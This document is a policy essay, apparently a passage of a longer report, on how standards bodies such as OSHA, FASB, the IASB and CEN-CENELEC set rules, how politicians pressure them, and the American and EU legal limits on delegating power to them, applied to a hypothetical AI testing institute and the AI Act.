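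Much of the delay comes from what OSHA must prove. Courts have required it to show that a standard is technically possible and affordable, and some have demanded this industry by industry. To gather evidence, staff depend on employers who let them visit, and a formal survey takes at least a year to design and get approved. If a rule would seriously affect many small businesses, OSHA must consult a panel of them, which adds about eight months. Courts also examine OSHA's evidence more closely than most agencies' evidence.

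Changes in priorities also delay standards. In the late 1990s OSHA assigned nearly 50 full-time staff, instead of the usual five or so, to a rule on injuries from repetitive or strenuous work, and other standards had to wait. Congress then cancelled the rule. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) quotes Revae Moran, who directed the GAO study, as saying that 19 years for the scaffold rule "doesn't necessarily make sense". A lawyer for the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, blamed OSHA for starting to write rules before talking to employers.

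OSHA can issue an emergency standard without the usual procedure, but it must show that workers face grave danger and replace the standard within six months. It issued nine between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked five of them at least in part. In 1983 it used an emergency standard to lower the asbestos limit, and estimated that six months of the new limit would prevent at least 80 deaths. A court found the estimate too uncertain and threw the standard out. OSHA issued no more emergency standards in the period GAO studied.

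### Do specialists judge compliance well?

An up-to-date standard protects people only if inspectors notice when someone breaks it. American hospitals are inspected by both specialists and government inspectors, so the two can be compared. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, pays only hospitals that meet its conditions on safety and quality. A hospital can show that it meets them through a state inspection or accreditation by an approved private body, usually the Joint Commission, a non-profit that charges hospitals for its inspections.

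In 2004 GAO compared the Joint Commission's inspections of a sample of accredited hospitals with inspections that state agencies made soon afterwards. In most of the hospitals where state inspectors found serious breaches of Medicare's conditions, the Joint Commission had found none. This is poor performance for a specialist body, although the comparison assumes that the state inspectors were right, and conditions in a hospital can change between visits. The comparison did not cover a new inspection method that the Joint Commission was introducing that year.

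The finding does not show whether patients suffered as a result. Lam and colleagues examined this in the BMJ in 2018, comparing older Medicare patients at accredited hospitals with those at hospitals that relied on state inspections, and adjusting for differences between the patients and between the hospitals. Death rates within 30 days did not differ significantly. Patients with medical conditions were slightly less likely to be readmitted after a stay at an accredited hospital, but surgical patients were not. Patients rated their experience slightly higher at the state-inspected hospitals.

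Hospitals choose which inspection to have, so the small differences may reflect differences between the hospitals rather than the inspections. The study also had no group without inspections, so it can show that private accreditation had no clear advantage over the public alternative, but not how much either system achieves. Like the laboratory that tested cladding for its manufacturers, the Joint Commission depends on fees from the organizations it assesses, but neither study tested whether the fees affected the assessments.

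### Why revision is slow, and what might speed it up

Section 6(a) limited how long OSHA could use the shortcut, but not how long the resulting rules would last. OSHA needed no evidence of its own to adopt a limit in 1971, but it needs a full record to change one. In August 1971 it reissued the chemical limits as printed tables that no longer referred to any ACGIH publication, according to OSHRC's *Senco Products Inc*. ACGIH kept revising its values, but the tables stayed the same. When a court rejects a new limit, the old one returns, so a company that prefers the old limit gains from delay even if it eventually loses its case.

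The same procedure also slows the removal of protections. In July 2025 OSHA proposed changes to what it called outdated regulations, in line with a presidential order on deregulation (OSHA's *Deregulatory Rulemaking*). More than a year later it was still gathering views. Hearings on several proposals, including ones on sawmills and textile mills, were to begin on 19 August 2026, according to OSHA (2026). The agency also reopened 14 proposals on respirators for further comment, AIHA (2026) reported. Simpler procedures would help a government weaken limits as much as tighten them.

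Compulsory review dates are one possible remedy. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review certain pollution standards at least every eight years, while OSHA has no such duty. Deadlines seem to help. Of the 58 OSHA standards GAO studied, the nine with deadlines from Congress or a court took about 55 months on average, roughly half as long as the others. But for at least three of the nine, Congress had also exempted OSHA from some of the usual steps, so the deadline was not the only difference. EPA officials said they struggled to meet their own deadlines for lack of money.

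A review date would at least require OSHA to state publicly whether a limit was still adequate. NERC had no such prompt on cold weather. But OSHA would still have to prove the risk for each substance, and without more staff it might miss the dates. Letting old limits expire would put more pressure on the agency, but any delay in replacing them would leave workers with no limit.

Updating standards automatically unless the regulator objects would be faster, and this already applies to some infant products. If OSHA's limits had followed ACGIH's list in this way, most would be far newer, but federal law would also have adopted ACGIH's mistakes. In 1982 ACGIH raised its recommended limit for trimethyl phosphite, an industrial chemical, from 0.5 to 2 ppm after Mobil reported no eye damage among 179 workers. Under automatic updating, the weaker limit would have become law unless someone at OSHA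 had examined Mobil's unpublished data and objected. A right to object is useful only if the agency has enough experts to use it, as NIST's experience with the NSA showed.

Some experts GAO interviewed suggested that Congress let OSHA revise a group of outdated health standards together, using industry consensus standards as its evidence. This would overcome the 1992 ruling, which rested on the wording of the 1970 Act, and OSHA would still take public comment and make the decision. It would not help with hazards that have no consensus standard yet. A lack of standards has also delayed the EU's rules for AI. In 2011 the US Chamber of Commerce supported updating the exposure limits, as unions and professional associations had long done. These groups would still have to agree on whose limits to use, and the 1989 rule also had wide support until companies and unions saw its limits for particular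 chemicals.

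## Can a standards body hold out against politicians?

OSHA's chemical limits rarely change because each revision must survive in court. Accounting standards are much easier to change. The private boards that write them can revise them after a public comment period, and listed companies must then follow the new version. Companies that dislike a proposal therefore have to fight it before it is adopted, and they have often asked politicians for help.

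### How a private board got its authority

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has legal authority to decide how listed companies prepare their accounts, but it has historically left most of this work to private bodies. In December 1973 it announced that it would treat the standards of the new Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) as authoritative unless it decided otherwise. The SEC later explained that it had wanted the private sector's expertise and resources (SEC, 2003). It kept the power to set standards itself, but according to the magazine CFO, by 2003 it had formally overruled FASB only once, in the 1970s, over oil and gas exploration costs.

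The 1973 arrangement rested on the SEC's own policy. After the accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, Congress set conditions in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The SEC may recognise a private body's standards as "generally accepted" only if most of the body's trustees have had no ties to accounting firms for at least two years. The body must also decide by majority vote, respond promptly to new problems and consider whether to align its standards with international ones.

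In April 2003 the SEC confirmed that FASB met these conditions. It added that it expected notice of planned appointments so that it could comment, and that FASB should deal with urgent issues within a time the SEC found acceptable. FASB's parent, the private Financial Accounting Foundation, makes the final choice of members. In August 2026 it named Hillary Salo as the next chair (Cohn, 2026, *Hillary Salo named next FASB chair*).

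The Act also changed how FASB is funded. About a third of its budget had come from voluntary contributions by accounting firms, their professional institute and some 1,000 companies, according to CFO magazine. Listed companies now pay a compulsory fee based on their market value. The auditors' regulator collects the fee, and the SEC, which oversees that regulator, reviews FASB's budget. In a notice on the fee, the SEC described the aim as an "independent, stable source of funding".

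### Stock options, 1993 to 2004

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy shares at a fixed price for a number of years. Under a 1972 rule, a company usually counted an option as a cost only if that price was below the market price on the day it granted the option. A company with shares trading at $50 could give a manager ten-year options at $50 and report no cost, although an investor would have paid cash for the same right. In June 1993 FASB proposed that companies estimate the value of options when granting them and deduct it from profit.

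Technology companies relied heavily on options, and their employees organised a protest rally in Silicon Valley. The six largest accounting firms objected in a joint letter, according to the SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options*. Many opponents argued that nobody could estimate the options' value reliably, and that start-ups would cut their option plans and lose staff. FASB answered that investors trade similar options every day. It also said that a company would have no good reason to drop a plan that raised revenue by more than it cost.

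Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to block FASB's stock option ruling. According to *S.1175 to overturn FASB's stock option ruling* (McCormick, 1993), he conceded that FASB's approach might be defensible "as a matter of abstract accounting theory" but called it unnecessary from the standpoint of jobs and competitiveness. FASB's chairman, Dennis Beresford, later told CFO that the bill would effectively have put the board out of business.

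On 3 May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge FASB to keep the existing treatment, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 98*. The resolution was not binding. The same day, senators voted 94 to 2 (ProPublica's *Senate Vote 97*) for a resolution that Congress should not impair FASB's objectivity by legislating accounting rules. At least 82 senators must have voted for both.

Beresford (1994) wrote to Senator Carl Levin, the sponsor of the resolution on accounting principles, that FASB had "neither the mandate nor the competence" to judge the economic effects its opponents predicted. Its job was to make sure financial reports were credible. In June he refused a request from Lieberman and Senator Barbara Boxer for a quicker decision, writing that FASB could not cut short its procedures "just because our proposal was unpopular".

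Six months later the board gave way. Its final standard, issued in October 1995, encouraged companies to deduct the cost but let them keep the old method if they disclosed in a note what their profit would have been had they deducted it. The board still believed that deducting the cost would make accounts more accurate, but it said the dispute had "threatened the future of accounting standards setting in the private sector" (FASB, 1995). It said it had chosen disclosure to end the argument, not because it thought this the best solution. Two of the seven members dissented, arguing that controversy did not justify leaving a measurable cost out of the accounts.

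The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, publicly defended FASB's independence but then advised the board to retreat. He later called this advice "the biggest mistake I made" in eight years at the SEC. One of the dissenters, James Leisenring, also thought the retreat was a mistake but said the board had had "no support from anyone".

FASB tried again in 2003, and Congress again tried to stop it. In July 2004 the House voted 312 to 111 for a bill that limited the expense to options granted to a company's five highest-paid executives, according to NCEO's *House Votes to Block Options Expensing; FASB Says Delay Possible* (2004). The bill also required companies to assume that their share price never fluctuated, which removes much of an option's estimated value. U.S. Congress' *Stock Option Accounting Reform Act* used the recognition clause from Sarbanes-Oxley to bar the SEC from recognising any standard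 on expensing options that did not follow the bill's terms. Sarbanes-Oxley had strengthened FASB's position, but it also gave Congress a place to attach an exception.

This time FASB had allies. The SEC supported it throughout, and nearly 300 companies had already begun deducting the cost voluntarily. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee opposed interference in FASB's work. Two Democratic and two Republican senators also backed the board, according to Accounting Today's *Accounting Rulemakers Get Support from Senate* (2004). The Senate never passed the House bill, and FASB (2004) published the mandatory rule that December, 20 years after it first took up the question.

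### One week in October 2008

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body based in London, writes the standards the EU requires its listed companies to use. Each new standard binds them only after the EU endorses it. In 2008 the IASB's rules required banks to value assets held for trading at current market prices, so falling prices immediately reduced their profits. Banks could not move these assets into a category that avoided the losses. American rules allowed this in rare circumstances, and EU leaders complained that European banks were at a disadvantage.

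On 7 October European finance ministers called for the difference to end. The IASB's trustees let the board suspend its normal procedures, and it issued an amendment on 13 October. The board finished the work in about a week without publishing a draft for comment, according to a summary by accounting firm KPMG in The Philippine Star (2008). The EU's accounting advisers also skipped public consultation and recommended endorsement the next day (EFRAG's *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments*). The European Commission applied the change from the third quarter of 2008, which had already ended (Commission press release, carried by Mondo Visione).

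Many banks used the amendment. The audit firm Mazars found in *Widespread use of the amendment to IAS 39* that 11 of the 12 European banks in its small sample had reclassified assets and so avoided €13.5 billion of losses.

The IASB's chairman, David Tweedie, almost resigned over the pressure, according to Compliance Week. It also reported that the board soon had to plan a correction because the amendment left the treatment of some complex debt investments unclear. In its haste, the board therefore sacrificed some technical quality as well as consultation.

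The amendment had a defensible aim, and The Accountant reported widespread support for it within the profession, but it only narrowed a real difference from American practice. Notes of the board's meeting in IAS Plus' *Reclassification of Financial Instruments Under IAS 39* record an objection that copying the American permission to reclassify without the American method of measuring later losses would not put banks on equal terms.

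### Three weeks in spring 2009

American banks had the same complaint about market prices. They argued that buyers had disappeared and the few remaining sales were distressed, so the prices did not reflect what the assets were worth. In October 2008 Congress ordered the SEC to study the question. That December the SEC concluded that using market prices in accounting had not played a major part in the crisis, but it recommended that FASB improve its guidance (Mondaq, 2009).

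On 12 March 2009 a House subcommittee questioned FASB's chairman, Robert Herz. He testified that it was not the role of accounting standard setters to "try to dampen or counter" the economic effects of honest reporting, according to IAS Plus' *FASB chairman's comments on mark-to-market* (2009). The subcommittee's chairman, Paul Kanjorski, warned that Congress would have "no other option than to act itself" if standard setters did not act. Members asked Herz whether FASB could finish new guidance by 2 April.

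FASB published proposals within days and approved them on 2 April, three weeks after the hearing (Journal of Accountancy, *FASB Approves New Mark-to-Market Guidance*, 2009). One part clarified how to value assets when few were trading. Another made it easier for banks to avoid writing down debt investments. The third required companies to disclose the market values of their financial assets more often (Journal of Accountancy, 2009).

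Investor groups, including the CFA Institute, complained that political pressure had damaged FASB's independence. FASB's parent foundation replied that the comment period, though short, met the established minimum, according to the blog Financial Executives (2009). Unlike the IASB, FASB had at least consulted, and it was already planning guidance on some of these questions for June. Congress clearly changed the timetable, but its effect on the content is harder to judge because nobody knows what FASB would have written with three more months.

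### Does it matter who sits on the board?

Beresford and Herz both defended their boards as neutral. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, tested whether members' backgrounds were related to the standards they proposed. They examined 149 of FASB's draft standards from 1973 to 2007 and the careers and political affiliations of all 39 FASB members and 41 SEC commissioners who served in that period.

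Allen and Ramanna judged each draft on two qualities accountants value, reliability (how far readers can trust a figure) and relevance (how useful it is for their decisions). The price a company paid for a building ten years ago is reliable, for example, but an estimate of its current price is more relevant to a buyer. To avoid relying on their own judgement, they used 908 comment letters in which the largest audit firms had assessed the drafts.

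FASB members who had worked in investment banking or investment management were more likely to propose standards that the auditors thought would raise relevance and lower reliability. This was partly because they tended to favour current market values, the method at issue in 2008 and 2009. A background in auditing made no detectable difference. Boards with more Democrats showed the opposite pattern to boards with more financiers, but the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for financial careers.

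The results held when the researchers left out each regulator in turn, so no single person explains them. But audit firms have interests of their own, including a fear of lawsuits over figures they cannot verify. The study also can't separate members' sincere beliefs from industry influence over appointments. Finance's share of both the economy and FASB's seats grew over these decades. Still, the study undermines the idea that any seven qualified accountants would reach the same answer.

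### Corruption or accountability?

The retreat on stock options is the best evidence that political pressure corrupts technical judgement. FASB dropped a proposal it still thought was right, citing the threat to its future as one reason. A section of the American Bar Association had warned in April 1994 that accounting information loses credibility if people think it has been slanted towards a particular result. Critics also blamed the practice of leaving option costs out of earnings for inflated share prices and the frauds that followed. That is harder to establish, because from the mid-1990s companies had to disclose the costs in notes that investors could read.

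The argument for political intervention is that accounting rules move wealth, and nobody elects the people who write them. A write-down can reduce a bank's capital enough to bring in its supervisors, and taxpayers may have to pay for a rescue. Representative David Dreier, who led the 2003 campaign against deducting option costs, called the matter "a public policy issue", not an accounting one. Beresford's admission that FASB could not judge economic effects arguably helps this argument, because someone with a mandate should then judge them.

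FASB's reply is more persuasive. As Beresford told Levin, a cost exists whether or not a company reports it, and leaving it out only withholds information. Congress can subsidise start-ups, and bank regulators can change how much capital banks must hold, without making the accounts less accurate. Voters can also see and weigh the cost of such measures.

Bischof, Daske and Sextroh (2018), in *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?*, compared House members' statements and sponsorship of bills with their voting records and the campaign donations they received. When a debate turned on bank rescues or executive pay, members' general political views helped explain who got involved. When it turned on technical details, as in spring 2009, connections to the affected industries mattered most. Donations are an imperfect measure of influence, since companies also give to politicians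 who already agree with them. Still, the finding suggests that politicians are least likely to be acting on voters' wishes when they intervene in the details of a standard.

Accountability also depends on who takes responsibility. The SEC can reject a standard in its own name, and Congress can pass a law. In 2004 the House voted openly for a bill, the Senate let it lapse, and the standard stood. Accountability was poor in 1994, when Congress passed no law and the SEC overruled nothing, but FASB issued a standard it considered second best and took responsibility for it.

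### What secure funding protected

Because of the compulsory fee, technology companies and accounting firms that opposed FASB in 2004 could not punish it by stopping their donations. This may have helped the board to persist, but support from the SEC and investors had also grown since 1994, and the fee had only just begun. The three cases contain no evidence that a donor's threat decided the earlier outcome.

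Secure funding did not protect FASB from political pressure in 2009. It had received the fee for about six years when Kanjorski threatened its authority, not its income. Members of Congress had also introduced a bill to create a new federal body to oversee accounting standards. The laboratory in the AD-X2 affair was similarly vulnerable, because Congress funded it but the cabinet could still dismiss its director. The European threat to the IASB was also similar, because a standard has little force in the EU without the EU's endorsement.

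The fee also shifted some of FASB's dependence from companies to Washington. Beresford warned in 2003 that FASB might have become less independent of politicians, because the SEC could "give them a hard time with their budget". That does not appear to have happened in the 2004 dispute, when the SEC was FASB's strongest supporter, but that support depended on who led the SEC.

Compulsory fees can themselves provoke complaints. O'Donnell (2026), in *Why critics say 'unfair' GASB fee warrants revisiting*, reported that a campaign group, Truth in Accounting, wrote to the SEC in June 2026 to object to the similar fee that supports FASB's sister board for state and local governments. The same month, the Supreme Court overturned nearly a century of precedent limiting presidential power over independent agencies such as the SEC, according to Bramwell (2026), in *For Crucial Federal Agencies, the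 Veneer of Independence is Stripped Away*. A president who wants a different accounting standard now has more influence over the SEC commissioners who review FASB's budget.

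## Who can lawfully give a standards body this power?

FASB's authority began as an SEC policy, and Congress set conditions on it 29 years later. Courts in both the United States and the European Union limit the power a government may give an outside body. American judges mainly ask who makes the final decision, while European judges ask how much discretion the outside body has and whether the public can read the resulting rules.

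A body has legal authority if the legislature or agency that empowered it was entitled to do so. Public acceptance is separate, and depends on whether the people subject to the body's rules think they ought to follow them. Employers ridiculed OSHA's toilet-seat rule even though it was lawful, while most power companies followed NERC's standards before any law required them to.

### Private bodies under American law

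In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their miners negotiate wages and hours that bound everyone else in their districts. In *Carter v. Carter Coal*, the Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the competitors they were regulating.

Congress amended the law, and in 1940 the Court upheld the new version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*. Boards of coal producers now proposed minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The arrangement was lawful because the boards were subordinate to the commission.

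The agency does not have to use its power to reject a private body's work often. Phone companies must pay into a fund that keeps telephone services affordable across the country, and a private non-profit estimates how much the fund needs. In 2025 opponents told the Supreme Court that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rubber-stamped the estimates, but the Court upheld the scheme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the justices found it enough that the estimates could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". An agency can therefore lawfully approve a private standard even if it lacks the experts to question it.

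The ruling is less reassuring for FASB. The SEC can override its standards but does not approve each one before it takes effect.

### The horse-racing authority

The main American dispute now concerns horse racing. In 2020 Congress let a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's choice.

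In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this put a private body above a public one. Congress responded by allowing the FTC to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended system accept the Authority's rule-making, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), an account of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

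The courts disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, search, issue subpoenas, impose fines and sue. In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down these powers in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* because the Authority could use them without the FTC's permission. The FTC can reverse a penalty later, but by default the penalty applies in the meantime, and an accused trainer may settle rather than wait.

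The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, had upheld the same powers in December 2025. It found that reviewing the Authority's actions afterward was enough, and noted that the FTC could write a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission before acting. Because the challengers attacked the law as a whole, they also had to show that no application of it could be valid, which is difficult.

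Both sets of losing parties, including the federal government, asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and their petitions were still pending in early September 2026. The Fifth Circuit suspended its ruling in the meantime.

The Fifth Circuit contrasted the FTC with the SEC, which oversees a private regulator of stockbrokers. The SEC can enforce that regulator's rules itself, remove its directors and withdraw its registration. By this reasoning, NERC's authority looks legally safer than the horse-racing body's, because FERC can reject a grid standard on policy grounds and penalise companies directly.

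Some critics would rather treat such bodies as part of the government. Berry (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that the directors of a body with government power must be appointed the way federal officers are. By default, the president nominates officers and the Senate confirms them. To decide whether a body is part of the government, courts look beyond the label Congress gives it. In cases about the rail company Amtrak, the Supreme Court asked whether the government had created the body, set its goals and kept the right to appoint most of its directors. The Fifth Circuit applied this test to the horse-racing body and found it private.

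### Officials the president can now dismiss

A private body thus needs a public agency above it, and in 2026 the president gained more control over many of those agencies. Congress had allowed the president to dismiss members of dozens of commissions only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this restriction was unconstitutional for FTC commissioners. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed the restriction.

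The majority reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases or sues companies, and that the Constitution gives all such power to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar removal protections at other commissions, including FERC, are now "on precarious legal footing". On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the bank's distinct history. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

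Under these two lines of American cases, a private body can draft rules only if a public agency can overrule it, and the president can now probably dismiss the people who run that agency. So a private board can draft rules without politicians' involvement, but it can't keep them out of the final decision.

The ruling matters less for the people who run NIST and its AI institute, because they already had no protection from at-will dismissal. The Court left open whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officials who answer to a department head. But under the ruling, Congress probably cannot create a future commission of AI evaluators that has both binding power over companies and members whom the president may not dismiss at will.

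An institute that only measures and publishes might have a better claim to protection, because Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged in *Slaughter* that not every office carries executive power. But Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve. Neither is much like a testing laboratory.

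Congress could instead make it harder for a commission to act without broad support. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority of votes. On a commission divided by party, requiring more votes would give the minority a say. But a president who dismissed the minority members could then leave the commission unable to act, which would suit an administration that wanted no new rules.

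### How much discretion Europe allows

The European rule comes from a dispute over scrap metal. In the 1950s the High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, had two bodies set up under Belgian private law run a scheme for subsidising imported scrap and work out what each steel company owed. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill, and in 1958 the European Court of Justice annulled the decision ordering it to pay.

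The Court held that an institution cannot delegate wider powers than it has itself, or free the recipient from duties that bind the institution, such as giving reasons and answering to the courts. It ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks that it can check against objective criteria, but not discretion wide enough to amount to making economic policy, because that would shift responsibility to people the treaty had not chosen.

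Judges have since relaxed the rule somewhat for public agencies. In 2014 the Court let the EU's securities regulator impose emergency bans on short selling, a way of betting on falling prices. The legislation specified when the regulator could act and whom it had to consult, and the regulator's decisions could be challenged in court.

The Court addressed European standards more directly in 2016. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, which swells when it reacts with air and water, and the floors cracked. The outcome of the contract dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the European Court could interpret a text that a private committee had written.

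The European Court of Justice said it could interpret the standard because the standard was part of EU law. The Commission had asked for the standard, supervised the work, and given it legal effect by publishing a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. The ruling helps justify the system because it treats the committee's work as a step under public control. It also weakens the argument that a standard is a purely private document whose owner may restrict access to it.

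### Paying to read the rules

A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking tested this in 2022. EU law caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke and requires laboratories to measure them by methods set out in standards that ISO sells. The foundation argued that the method understated what smokers inhale. Filters have tiny holes that let in fresh air, and a smoker's fingers and lips cover some of them, but the testing machine leaves them open.

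In *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd*, the European Court upheld the law. The methods bound manufacturers because manufacturers had access to them through their national standards bodies. But the EU had never published the methods in the *Official Journal*, so the authorities could not rely on them against the general public, including the foundation, which said the methods were too weak.

Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel released from products that touch the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the European Court overturned the refusal. It held that people need to be able to read standards that form part of EU law, partly to check whether a product complies. The Court did not decide whether the standards were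 under copyright.

American courts have reached a narrower result. Public.Resource.Org also republished standards that federal regulations cite, and ASTM, NFPA and a third standards body sued. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that posting them for non-commercial use was fair use. It noted that after some 15 years of posting, the standards bodies had no economic analysis showing harm. The ruling protects people who republish a standard, but it doesn't require an agency to provide a free copy.

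Standards bodies reply that free access threatens the income that pays for their work. This is a serious objection for ASTM, which depends on sales. A government that makes a private standard compulsory could pay for public access through a charge like NERC's, though the standards body might then depend more on the government.

### One AI law in two legal systems

Suppose a law bars companies from releasing an advanced AI model unless it passes "the current tests" of the fictional Model Testing Institute.

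If the institute is private, the main problem under U.S. law is the word "current". Whenever the institute changed a test, it would change the law without the agency approval that *Consumers' Research* requires. Congress could avoid this by naming the edition published on a particular date, but the tests would go out of date, as OSHA's chemical limits did. It would be better for a federal agency to approve, reject or modify each new edition. The delay can be short, since the FTC has 60 days to decide on a horse-racing rule. Updating the tests automatically unless the agency objects, as with some infant products, would be faster but harder to defend, because a court would have to treat the agency's silence as approval.

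A private institute's verdict would also stop a company from selling its product. If the verdict took effect before any official had reviewed it, the Fifth Circuit's objection to the horse-racing penalties would probably apply. A safer design would have the institute report the result and the agency decide whether the company may release the model. Rival AI companies should not run the institute, because that would raise the same complaint that succeeded in *Carter*.

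If the institute were a government office, like the AI institute inside NIST, the rule on private bodies would not apply. Congress would only need to set a general policy and the limits of the office's power, for example by telling it to test whether AI models give serious help with biological weapons. The Supreme Court has upheld much vaguer instructions, including one to set "fair and equitable" prices. But the office would normally have to give public notice and take comments before making a new test compulsory, unless Congress waived those steps. Any official who makes binding decisions must also be properly appointed, and that official or their superior would answer to the president.

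In the EU, the simplest choice would be the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Legislators can authorise the Commission to update technical details while Parliament and the member states keep some control. If the law named an outside institute, *Meroni* would limit its role. The institute could use criteria set by the law or the Commission to measure whether a model gives working instructions for a type of weapon the law specifies. It probably could not decide how much risk society should accept, because that is a policy choice. A company whose model failed would also need a way to challenge the result in court.

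AI testers often keep their questions secret, because a developer could train a model on them and the score would then mean little. But under the EU's publication rules, as applied in the cigarette case, authorities could not rely on an unpublished test against members of the public. A standards body could publish the method, the pass mark and sample questions while keeping the live questions confidential, much as schools do with exams. No court has yet decided whether that would be enough for a compulsory AI test.

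In a version that should work in both systems, legislators would name the risks and a public authority would set the pass mark. The institute would design and run the tests, and the authority would approve each edition of the tests and decide whether a model may be released. This process would be slower, which matters when developers release new models every few months. An emergency power to change a test immediately, subject to prompt review, would recover some of the lost speed.

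### Can good results make up for narrow participation?

A court can approve this arrangement without asking whether anyone accepts it. Political scientists usually analyze acceptance using Fritz Scharpf's distinction between legitimacy based on participation (input) and legitimacy based on results (output). Vivien Schmidt later added the quality of the process in between. The law covers these three unevenly. *Consumers' Research* requires public control but not broad participation, and the European access cases deal mostly with process.

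The horse-racing dispute shows why process matters separately from results, since making horses safer would not resolve the complaints against the Authority. According to FBT Gibbons, much of the industry's frustration is less about the Authority's existence than about enforcement seen as uneven or unfair. A trainer can be liable for a banned substance in a horse without having known of it. The Authority and its enforcement unit choose the arbitrator, and critics say the accused have little chance to gather evidence. Churchill Downs, the racecourse that hosts the Kentucky Derby, also challenged how the Authority divided its costs, and in April 2026 a federal judge found the formula arbitrary.

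The first argument for relying on results is that participation often works poorly. Few tenants or factory workers attend standards meetings, while companies can send as many people as the rules allow. The steel companies' recruits made the NFPA meeting larger but no more representative. Someone who lives in a tall building probably cares more about whether the cladding burns than about who sat on the committee. Small expert bodies can also act quickly, and *The Resilience of Private Authority in Times of Crisis* (Delimatsis, 2023) counts this among the reasons private regulators have lasted.

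The first of two main arguments against it is that people disagree about what a good result is, as governments did over ractopamine. A body that leaves out some of those people and then points to its results is using a measure of success they never agreed to.

A standards body's results often come too late, or are too hard for outsiders to judge. The NSA's changes to the tables in the Data Encryption Standard made it stronger, while its advice on Dual_EC_DRBG was bad. Cryptographers distrusted both, and the two cases looked much the same from outside.

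Delimatsis argues that private regulators in finance and manufacturing have stayed dominant through crises they partly caused. That is a reason to doubt that standards bodies lose power when they fail, as they should if results justify that power. His chapter is mostly theoretical and uses selected examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Still, ASME kept its place in American law after losing the Hydrolevel case, and NFPA kept its place after steel companies packed its meeting.

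Good results can make up for narrow participation when the task is mainly measurement and outsiders can check the work. The competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard met both conditions. Only specialists could take part, but anyone could try to break the designs. Good results are a weaker substitute for wide participation when a body decides whom to protect and how much to give up for that protection. The invented AI institute could rely largely on experts to design its tests, provided that outside researchers could examine the design. The pass mark needs wider participation because it determines how much danger the public must accept, and a year without a disaster would not prove that the institute had set it correctly.

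## What has happened to the standards behind the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act leaves many choices about acceptable risk to private committees. The Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, sets general requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply the technical detail. They missed their 2025 deadline, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

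### From request to legal effect

A system is high-risk if companies or authorities use it for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education, welfare benefits or policing. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside check under existing EU law, as many medical devices do. Articles 9 to 15 of the Act require these systems to have, among other things, risk management, suitable data, activity logs, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. In most cases the company assesses its own compliance.

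CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the European Commission asked them for standards in ten areas. Most of the areas match Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, and the others include quality management. The two bodies gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. By November 2025 it had 40 projects finished or under way, 31 of them intended as harmonised standards, according to *European standardization in flux*, a 2026 study by the Amsterdam political scientists Hennessy and Mügge.

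Experts from companies, universities and other organisations draft the text in working groups. The national bodies then collect comments and vote. A 2022 amendment to EU law lets only these bodies decide on standards the Commission has requested, because the Commission worried that multinationals had gained too many votes in ETSI, the European telecoms standards body. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, which gives companies that follow the standard the presumption of conformity.

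If the standards bodies refuse a request, deliver late or give too little protection to fundamental rights, the Act lets the Commission write its own rules, called common specifications. The Commission may do so only if it has not cited a suitable standard and does not expect to within a reasonable time. A company that follows the specifications gets the same presumption, and one that does not must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. This formally gives the Commission more power than FERC, which can reject a grid standard but cannot write one. However, the common specifications were late too, as legislators acknowledged when they postponed the requirements.

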